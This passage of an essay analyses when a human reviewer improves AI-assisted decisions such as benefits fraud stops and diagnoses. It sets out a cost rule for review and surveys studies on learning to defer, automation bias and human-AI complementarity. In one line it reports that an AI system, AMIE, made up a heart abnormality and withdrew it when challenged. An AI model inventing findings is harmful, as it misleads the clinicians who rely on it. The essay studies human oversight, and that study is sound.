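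If a reviewer rubber-stamps whatever the software proposes, then *h* = *p*, so the gain from her review is zero at any stakes, but the office still pays her.

Whether review helps depends on the reviewer's error rate on the cases she receives, which may be harder than average. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. The software was right on about 93% of the days it sent for review, so a reviewer had to be right more often than that to help. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

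A reviewer can also know more than the machine without reducing *h*. Suppose a caseworker's knowledge of a claimant would lower the probability of fraud from 95% to 85%. If the office stops payments above 80%, it would stop this claimant's payments either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists, each reading for five conditions. They varied the relative value of the two kinds of correct decision, which changes the cut-off, the probability of disease above which treatment is the better choice. At a cut-off of one half, all 25 pairings of radiologist and condition had some cases where the radiologist's opinion was worth having. At five sixths, 18 of the 25 had none, although the radiologists and the images were the same.

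The cost of review is also harder to estimate than a caseworker's hourly pay. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost, because time spent on one case delays the others in the queue. When the office is busy, *r* rises, so a case needs a higher risk of error to justify review.

### When a person's part has value of its own

So far the reviewer matters only because she changes the number of mistakes. If it is also worth something that a person took part, call that value *v*, and the rule becomes

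*L*(*p* − *h*) + *v* > *r*.

With *L* = 2,000, review is now worthwhile if *v* is above 20 euros when *h* = 9%, or above 60 euros when *h* = 11%.

Suppose the office sets *v* at 100 euros for every case. If the reviewer's error rate is 11%, review is worthwhile when a mistake costs 2,000 euros, because −20 + 100 is more than 40, but not when a mistake costs 20,000 euros, because −200 + 100 is less than 40. When the reviewer is less accurate than the machine, a fixed value for human participation therefore sends small decisions to the reviewer and leaves serious ones to the machine, which is the opposite of what most defenders of human decisions want.

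They can avoid this if *v* grows with the stakes, as it would on Susienka's view that graver decisions have a greater need for a person. For example, *v* could be set to *kL*, where *k* is the extra chance of a mistake worth accepting in return for a human decision. If *k* is 2 percentage points, the reviewer with an 11% error rate is worth having at 20,000 euros, since 20,000 × (−0.01 + 0.02) = 200. Claimants could be asked how much more risk of a wrong decision they would accept to have a person make it. Huq, who doubts that the wish for a human is more than a habit, would presumably put *k* near zero.

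A review that only rubber-stamps the AI's output adds nothing to *v*. Some people will also object to putting any price on human participation. If a claimant has a right to a human decision, the office can't withhold one because *v* is 10 euros too low. The right is then a constraint, and the formula can only help the office decide how to staff the review.

### Too few reviewers

If the office has too few reviewers to check every case, it should rank cases by net gain, *L*(*p* − *h*) + *v* − *r*, and work down the list until it runs out of reviewers or the gain reaches zero. If some reviews take much longer than others, gain per hour is a better guide. Yu and colleagues prove that, when cases are ranked by expected saving, each additional review saves no more than the one before, so the first few reviewers an office hires do the most good.

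This is different from sending reviewers the cases the software is least sure about. Suppose one claimant has *p* = 30%, *h* = 10% and 500 euros at stake, and another has *p* = 12%, *h* = 8% and 5,000 euros at stake. If we ignore *v* and both reviews cost the same, review gains 100 euros in the first case and 200 in the second. The second case should go to the caseworker first, even though the software is much more confident about it.

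In their X-ray experiment, Shah and colleagues compared ways of choosing which 5% of images a radiologist would read. A decision counted as correct if it agreed with the majority of the other four radiologists. With the cut-off at one half, ranking images by the expected gain from the radiologist's opinion added about 4.6 correct decisions per 100 images, compared with 4.0 for choosing the images closest to the cut-off and 1.8 for choosing at random. With the cut-off at five sixths, where the radiologist's opinion rarely changed the decision, ranking by expected gain had no consistent advantage over choosing the images closest to it.

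A person still has to correct the errors that the software finds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates review in the American food-benefit programme, with software flagging likely payment errors and staff also checking some unflagged cases. The study assumed that software would catch 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. When the software's rate fell to 60%, 25 jurisdictions could still reach the study's target. When the reviewers' rate fell to 60% instead, 24 could. Weaker review therefore hurt results at least as much as weaker software, partly because flagged cases got no further check.

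### Unequal and irreversible losses

With a single *L*, all mistakes count equally, but wrongly stopping a family's benefits and wrongly continuing them are different harms. In the river example, Yu and colleagues assume that missing a dangerously warm day is as bad as doing 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as doing three. If the reviewer is perfect, the software should hand over a day it classifies as safe when its chance of error is above 1%, and a day it classifies as dangerous only when that chance is above 33%.

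At the benefits office, suppose wrongly stopping payments costs 2,000 euros and wrongly continuing them costs 400. If a reviewer who makes no mistakes costs 40 euros a case, the office should review a proposed stop when the chance of error is above 2%, and a decision to keep paying when it is above 10%.

As with the appeals against refused claims, a reviewer can be worth having even if she adds more mistakes than she corrects. Suppose the software would stop payments to 100 claimants, and she spares six honest ones but also lets off seven who committed fraud. She has added one mistake overall, but she has prevented losses of 12,000 euros and caused losses of 2,800. That is a gain of 92 euros per case, well above her cost, which measuring her by accuracy alone would miss.

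*L* also depends on whether someone can undo the mistake. Suppose a wrong stop costs 500 euros if the claimant gets her money back quickly, and 20,000 if she loses her flat first. If 80% of wrongly accused claimants win an appeal in time, the average loss is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,400 euros. A reviewer who cuts the error rate from 10% to 9% then saves 44 euros per case, which barely covers her cost. If nobody can appeal in time, the same reviewer saves 200 euros. Review before the decision takes effect and appeals afterwards are therefore partly substitutes, but only if the harm can be undone and people use the appeals. In Michigan, where many people never saw their notices, probably far fewer than 80% appealed in time.

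Software can also perform well on average and still cause disasters, because rare events add little to the mean. Lonkar would set a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, and software that exceeded any of these limits would not be allowed to act alone, however well it performed otherwise. Showing that software stays below a very low limit takes many test cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is under one in 1,000, a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error. A child protection agency that makes 50 decisions a year to remove a child from home would need about 60 years to collect that many from its own work.

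### Learning where people do better

The rule needs a value of *h* for each case, and a caseworker is better at some cases than others. In a method called "learning to defer", developers train the software on records of people's decisions as well as on the correct answers, so that it hands over the cases where a person is likely to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. Under Chow's rule, a program that is bad at spotting this melanoma would hand such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer.

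Formally, let *s* be 1 if the software hands over a case and 0 if it decides. Training minimises the sum, over all past cases, of

(1 − *s*) × (the machine's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss).

Older methods use a fixed penalty where learning to defer uses the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case. If the person does better on some cases than others, learning to defer can take that into account.

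They tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using computer models to simulate human decision-makers who had some information the software lacked. In one test, the simulated person was less accurate overall than the software and made unreliable decisions about one group, such as younger defendants. The software learned to send that person fewer of the group's cases, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. When the simulated person was biased against a group, the software adjusted how often it deferred each group's cases to counteract the bias. Real people may be less predictable than these simulations.

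More elaborate methods don't always perform better. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the river data, two versions of learning to defer had losses equivalent to 1.05 and 1.31 reviews a day, compared with 0.42 for Chow's simple rule and 0.60 for a fully automatic system with a well-chosen threshold. The researchers had added the deferral step to a finished model and trained it on simulated experts, so the comparison may understate how well learning to defer can work. Still, an office should test the simple rule before buying a more complicated system.

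Learning to defer usually also assumes that the person's error rate stays the same whatever the software sends her. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that it may not. They showed that deferral methods hand over a disproportionate share of cases from rare categories. They also asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. People who saw an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, but the average was only 62% when nine in ten of the images were smooth. The researchers suspect that after a long run of the same answer, people begin to doubt themselves and switch. A fraud reviewer who receives almost only honest claims might make the same mistake, though professionals who get feedback on their decisions might not.

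### Sending questions instead of cases

The methods so far send either a whole case to a person or none of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide the case into factors. An AI system assesses all of them, and a person assesses only the few where her view would most improve the final prediction. At the benefits office, the software might match the wage records while a caseworker judges whether the claimant had a good excuse for reporting a job late.

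They call the choice of factors "dispatching". In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about factor *j* is roughly

*β*ⱼ² × Var(*H*ⱼ⊥).

*H*ⱼ⊥ is the part of the human's assessment that the AI's assessments can't predict, and its variance measures how large that part is. *β*ⱼ measures how strongly that part bears on the final outcome. A factor is worth a person's time only if both the variance and *β*ⱼ are large. If an AI system scores every applicant's honesty two points too high, its scores will constantly differ from people's, but a statistical model can subtract the two points, so asking a person adds little. The rule is optimal if the outcome depends linearly on the assessments and the office asks about the same factors in every case.

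Tan and colleagues tried the rule on 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average score reviewers gave on a ten-point scale. When asked for a score directly, GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, was off by 1.87 points on average. A statistical model fitted to GPT-5-mini's ratings of the ten aspects had an average error of about 0.70 points, and one fitted to human assessments of all ten had an average error of 0.481. Using the AI ratings plus human assessments of only three aspects gave an average error of 0.475.

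The three aspects were always the same: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the paper was and how much it mattered. Choosing different aspects for each paper brought no improvement, so in this setting a fixed list did as well as the formula. However, asking people about the two aspects where the software expected the AI and the human to disagree most gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than the rule did.

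These results are probably optimistic. Instead of asking reviewers three questions, the researchers used a language model to extract the human assessments from old reviews, which also supplied the scores they were predicting. When they used one reviewer's assessments to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using AI ratings alone and adding all ten human assessments. Matching past scores also doesn't show that those scores were right.

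The rule never sent the question of a paper's ethics to a person, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. A formula that learns from past variation can't be used to tell whether a factor is important if people rarely wrote about it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend "protected" factors, which the institution chooses in advance and always sends to a person. Protecting ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy. This is one way to treat human participation as a requirement instead of weighing its value against other goals.

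### Confidence that differs between groups

All these rules rely on an estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. The estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of error are errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate, and software's estimates of its own errors can be very inaccurate in unfamiliar conditions. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to a person. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, which was safe but left all the work to people.

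Calibration can also hold for the population as a whole and fail for a group within it. Suppose the benefits office reviews cases with more than an 8% chance of error, and the software reports 5% for claimants with foreign wage records when the true figure is 15%. None of them gets a review, though they need it most. If the software instead overstates their chance of error, putting it above 8%, they all wait for a caseworker while similar claimants get an answer the same day.

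Even when a system's confidence is accurate, relying on it can affect groups differently. A lender, for instance, has less data on people whom banks have long turned away, so its predictions about them tend to be less certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* examines this problem under British law, using consumer credit and predictions of reoffending as examples. If the system withholds its uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to unaided staff, applicants from under-represented groups more often face a slower process that depends on which loan officer they get. The rule never mentions race or sex, but its effects may still be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. Earlier research also found that withholding uncertain predictions can reduce accuracy for groups whose predictions were already the least accurate.

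The article's preferred approach is "selective friction", in which staff see every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. This removes the split between assisted and unassisted decisions, and the article suggests that a court would be more likely to find it proportionate. The article leaves open whether it produces better decisions, since staff may misread the flag or follow the prediction anyway. An office that uses a prediction's confidence to decide which cases go to people should at least measure, for each group, how many cases it sends, how long they wait and how often the result is wrong.

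### Who decides how bad a mistake is

Like the fraud threshold, *L* is a value judgement. The office's finance director and a family that has wrongly lost its benefits may choose very different values for it. Lonkar wants institutions to set *L* through a documented policy process, which at least lets outsiders see the number and dispute it.

People deciding whether to hire a reviewer don't always need to agree on exactly how much a mistake costs. If a reviewer costs 40 euros a case and cuts the error rate from 10% to 9%, hiring her is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than 4,000 euros. Someone who puts that loss at 6,000 euros and someone who puts it at 60,000 can therefore agree to hire her.

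Measuring the loss in money brings its own bias. If a bank set *L* by loan size, it would send large applications to experienced staff and leave small ones to the software, even though a small loan may matter more to a poor applicant than a large loan does to a rich one. Shah and colleagues warn that a disputed valuation of the loss can take human review away from whole groups of people, and recommend checking which groups lose it.

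The choice can also matter more than any improvement in the software. When Yu and colleagues raised only the assumed penalty for missing a dangerously warm day, from the equivalent of one review to 500, the share of days their system sent to a person rose from 1.7% to 44%.

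## Experiments on whether a human reviewer improves the decision

The review rule depends on *h*, the chance of a mistake after a person has looked at the case. Researchers can estimate *h* by giving the same cases to people working alone, to an AI system, and to people who can see the system's recommendations.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

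Hedges' *g* measures the size of each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This lets researchers combine studies that measured different things. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If reviewers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 would mean about 2.3 extra mistakes per 100 cases.

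Sellers of AI tools like to quote the first comparison, which measures whether software improves caseworkers' decisions. It doesn't help the benefits office much, because the office already has the software and needs to know whether involving a caseworker leads to better decisions than using the software alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, adding the system's advice gave better results than either achieved alone (*g* = 0.46). When the system did, letting people make the final decision gave worse results than using the system alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified photographs of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each task. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. On the hotel reviews, they were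 right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was four percentage points below the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system.

Tasks that required choosing between fixed options showed losses (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a possible gain (*g* = 0.19), though the interval included zero. Deciding whether to stop someone's benefits or refuse a loan is a choice between fixed options.

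An office that hasn't tested both its staff and its software doesn't know which is better, so it can't choose the better one, as the comparison assumes it can. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. The systems in the studies are also old, and most were not language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

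### Studies with language models

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The agents found 420 eligible papers, and the results were much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI system alone, which is needed to judge what a reviewer adds. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the models now in use.

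Pairs did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task. This fits the idea of sending a caseworker single questions rather than whole cases, but it is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways.

Conversation may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People got 55.5% right alone, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the models couldn't answer by themselves, so they weren't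 just copying the models' answers.

Among the recent studies, this result is the most favorable to human participation, but it concerns exam questions, which people can often check by working through them. A caseworker can't tell from a fraud score whether a wage record belongs to somebody else.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks closer to review. They asked 416 people to check facts, spot deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems and judge whether answers were biased, across 3,957 items. Groups of three, deciding by plurality vote without help, were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78%.

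Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and human group. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points worse than using only the human or only the AI, whichever was better. Handing over the right cases could have improved results a lot, but none of the rules identified those cases well enough.

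In one arrangement, people also got help from the model, which offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. By the study's figures, unaided groups would correct about 127 of the model's errors in every 1,000 items and spoil about 155 of its right answers, while groups with help would correct only about 71 errors and spoil about 107 right answers. Groups with help therefore agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The comparison was observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the shift.

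### How automation bias works

People who see a recommendation often stop checking it independently. At the benefits office, for example, the caseworker might open a file and see a fraud score of 0.92 before she reads anything else. The score has been right in most of the files she checked this month, and she can agree with it in one click, while checking takes ten minutes. So she reads the file expecting fraud and stops when she finds the undeclared wages. She doesn't ask whether the wages belong to another woman with the same name, because nothing she has read conflicts with the score.

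If the software is right 95% of the time and a reviewer can't tell which cases it gets wrong, the reviewer's most accurate policy is to agree every time, but then the review never changes a decision.

People defer more to answers that are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level reached without advice. Trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong output.

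An explanation gives the reviewer something to inspect, but *Unequal Uncertainty* cites several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept the machine's answer whether or not it was right. The benefits case suggests why. An explanation such as "undeclared wages of 1,900 euros in March" shows the caseworker how the software got from the wages to the fraud score, and she can find that reasoning sound. But the explanation repeats the mistaken record, so she has spent her ten minutes checking the reasoning instead of the record and is now more confident in a false result.

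Riedl and Weidmann found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but couldn't ask questions. On every item that the AI system got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Repetition may not prevent this. The researchers who ran another experiment report in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

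The form of an AI's explanation can affect how often doctors repeat its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's preferred diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other two formats. Perhaps the list, which is meant to keep a doctor's mind open, made it look as if someone had already considered the alternatives.

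Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Some of that gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

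### Biased advice about jobs and loans

Lawmakers often want a reviewer to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living, and reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work, and decided how much of the return on a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

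Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told those with AI help which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

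Without AI support, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but were still biased over nationality. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either system closely. Even when a system clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A reviewer can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many choices. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices about as strongly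 with AI as without it.

The experiment is a demanding test of human oversight in one respect: the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and not for preventing discrimination. Most of them would have earned more by following either system completely. A reviewer with a clear duty to look for discrimination might do better. But real recruiters and loan officers also work for people who want good employees and safe borrowers, and in interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Chiodo and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: understanding the system, having the self-control to act on one's judgement, having the power to intervene, and having intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. These professionals had the power to reject every recommendation,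 but it seems doubtful that their intentions matched the purpose of the oversight.

The interviewees also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Without that feedback, a loan officer who overrides the system cannot learn whether she was right.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the most careful trials, partly because examiners can grade a diagnosis without knowing who made it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

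The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a tool that performed much better than they did. They may have asked it poor questions, or stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the collaboration between doctors and AI by instructing a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians who took part scored an average of 75% with conventional resources and either 82% or 85% with the AI system, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The paper reports the system's score on its own as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The system's lead over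 the doctors working with it was not statistically significant, but the trial gives no sign that the doctors improved on its performance.

| Task and study | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (in Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews (in Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Checking AI output, with suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
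| Difficult diagnoses (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Difficult diagnoses, structured exchange (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the files of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed the patients, producing one assessment per patient with AMIE, a language-model system from Google, and one without it. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the assisted ones, and important omissions in 37.4% of the unaided assessments and 17.8% of the assisted ones.

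That is a large benefit for patients who can't reach a specialist. The cardiologists also caught some findings that AMIE had made up. When one of them challenged it about a heart abnormality that wasn't in the scan report, it withdrew the claim. But the trial didn't score AMIE alone, so it shows that AMIE helped the cardiologists without showing how much they improved on its work. Where the law requires a doctor anyway, a hospital most needs to know whether AMIE helps the doctor.

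Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in a wider review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, that clinicians working with language models did not always outperform the AI system alone, and that the evidence was still preliminary.

### The same case before judges and language models

Legal decisions are harder to grade than medical ones because competent judges can disagree about the answer. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, even when instructed to behave more like a human judge.

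In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

No judge reviewed the model's answer in either experiment, so the experiments don't measure what a reviewer adds, but they do show what a reviewing judge would likely change. If she softened GPT-4o's decision because the defendant seemed a decent man, a critic would count that as an error, while someone who shares Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's view of mercy might count it as the reason to have a judge at all. No experiment can settle this disagreement by scoring the answers, because writing the answer key requires choosing one of these views.

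### Remedies that researchers have tested

If seeing a recommendation makes a reviewer less independent, she could write down her own view first. Everett and colleagues compared doctors who made their own judgment first with doctors who saw the AI assessment first. They scored 82% and 85% respectively, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the doctors who saw the AI assessment first scored 8.9 points higher.

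Judging first may still be useful. The AI system in the trial was usually better than the doctors, so keeping them independent of it was likely to lower their scores. Judging first should help most when the system is wrong, so a trial with more system errors would be a fairer test. The researchers also noticed that the system's analysis sometimes echoed the doctor's, although they had instructed it to ignore her answers until it had made its own assessment. An office that wants two independent opinions may have to hide each from the other.

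Training is a popular remedy, but it doesn't appear to be enough on its own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced automation bias somewhat, but a great deal remained.

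In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests. As a warning signal, this half saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

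This is the clearest success among the remedies, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Shi and colleagues found that the AI models Sonnet and Gemini shared more of their mistakes with each other than either shared with people. A traffic light that depends on other models may therefore show green when all the models make the same mistake.

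The evidence for limiting workload is indirect. People defer more when checking is harder, so giving them too little time to check should have a similar effect. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. An official who signs forty orders an hour has ninety seconds for each, and there is little reason to expect the trial's results to apply to him. An office would have to measure for itself how many cases a fraud reviewer can handle before she starts correcting fewer errors.

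### Where reviewers helped, and what the laboratory leaves out

People improved decisions most when they were better than the machine at the task, or could question it instead of just receiving its advice. Dividing the work and marking suspicious recommendations also look promising. None of these conditions guarantees a benefit at a particular office, but the office could test its reviewers on old cases whose correct outcome it now knows, including some that the software got wrong. It should count both how many errors the reviewers correct and how many right answers they make wrong, because overall accuracy can stay almost the same while reviewers lose much of their ability to catch the machine's mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found.

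Laboratory tasks put people at an unfair disadvantage because the file usually contains everything there is to know. Gaudeul and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave their AI models the same information about applicants that the professionals would see. A real caseworker can phone the claimant and find out that the wages belong to someone else, which would reduce *h* in a way that most of these experiments can't detect. The professionals in the hiring and lending study said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than a machine, but the experiment gave them no chance to show it.

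Other features of laboratory experiments make reviewers look better than they would at work. When half the recommendations contain planted errors, a reviewer has many chances to become suspicious. If real software is wrong once in fifty cases, she may go days without seeing an error, which leaves her poorly prepared to notice one. Participants also know that researchers are watching, and they have no backlog or manager pressing them to work faster. They know that nobody will lose a flat because of their answer, which could make them less careful than they would be at work, or could spare them the pressure that makes officials afraid to override a system.

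These experiments mainly measure one of the five problems, mistakes about the individual case. They can also measure some kinds of discrimination, once the researchers have decided what counts as equal treatment. They mostly can't measure open value judgements, because scoring requires a correct answer. Riedl and Weidmann's moral reasoning questions had an answer key, so a high score shows that people agreed with whoever wrote it. Accuracy scores also don't measure whether somebody is accountable for the result, whether the claimant can contest it, or whether anyone involved in a diagnosis understood what it would mean for the patient.

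## What people subject to decisions want from a human

A benefits claimant may want things from a caseworker that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops about what people want from whoever decides about them, held with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all the researchers worked for Google or the polling company Ipsos. Each three-hour workshop began with an introduction to AI. Small groups then discussed imaginary organisations that wanted to use AI for stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores or policing. Each organisation was choosing among three systems, which mainly traded accuracy against the ability to explain, challenge or oversee the decisions.

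### Humanity and room to negotiate

Participants thought AI was fast and consistent but rigid. They wanted a person for compassion and respect, and for moral questions on which people disagree. A Finnish participant wanted someone who could explain a decision with empathy, "not just the machine, which says 'You're bad'".

They also wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the formal criteria. A claimant who negotiates may agree that the office has the facts right and has applied its rules correctly, but she asks for an exception anyway, rather than contesting a mistake or asking how to qualify next time. The woman who reported her new job three weeks late, after a death in the family, is in this position. A British participant who worked in social housing similarly said that a chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent,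 but that a tenant who says "I can't pay my rent because..." needs a person.

Some participants even valued human inconsistency. Two Americans agreed that they could call a credit card company at eleven, call again at one, and get a different answer, which gave them a second chance. Another participant missed the bank manager of the Old West, who would lend to a man because he knew the family. But negotiation favors people who are persuasive or well connected, and a newcomer whose family the manager didn't know would have been at a disadvantage. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that institutions automate partly to remove this kind of unfairness.

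A few participants preferred a less accurate system because its decisions would be easier to overturn. One American chose face recognition that was right only 75% of the time, reasoning that the police might use it to speed up an investigation but not as evidence. If everyone believes a system is 95% accurate, an innocent person it misidentifies will have trouble convincing anyone of the mistake.

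Participants saw little need for a person when the facts were plain, as with a parking fine or whether an athlete was in front of or behind a line. For strokes, they often put speed and accuracy first. One Finnish participant said a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". The severity of the consequences mattered, but so did whether the decision called for judgement and whether the person would get another chance, as a rejected borrower can at another bank but a defendant usually can't after a trial.

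### Who seems fairer, and why

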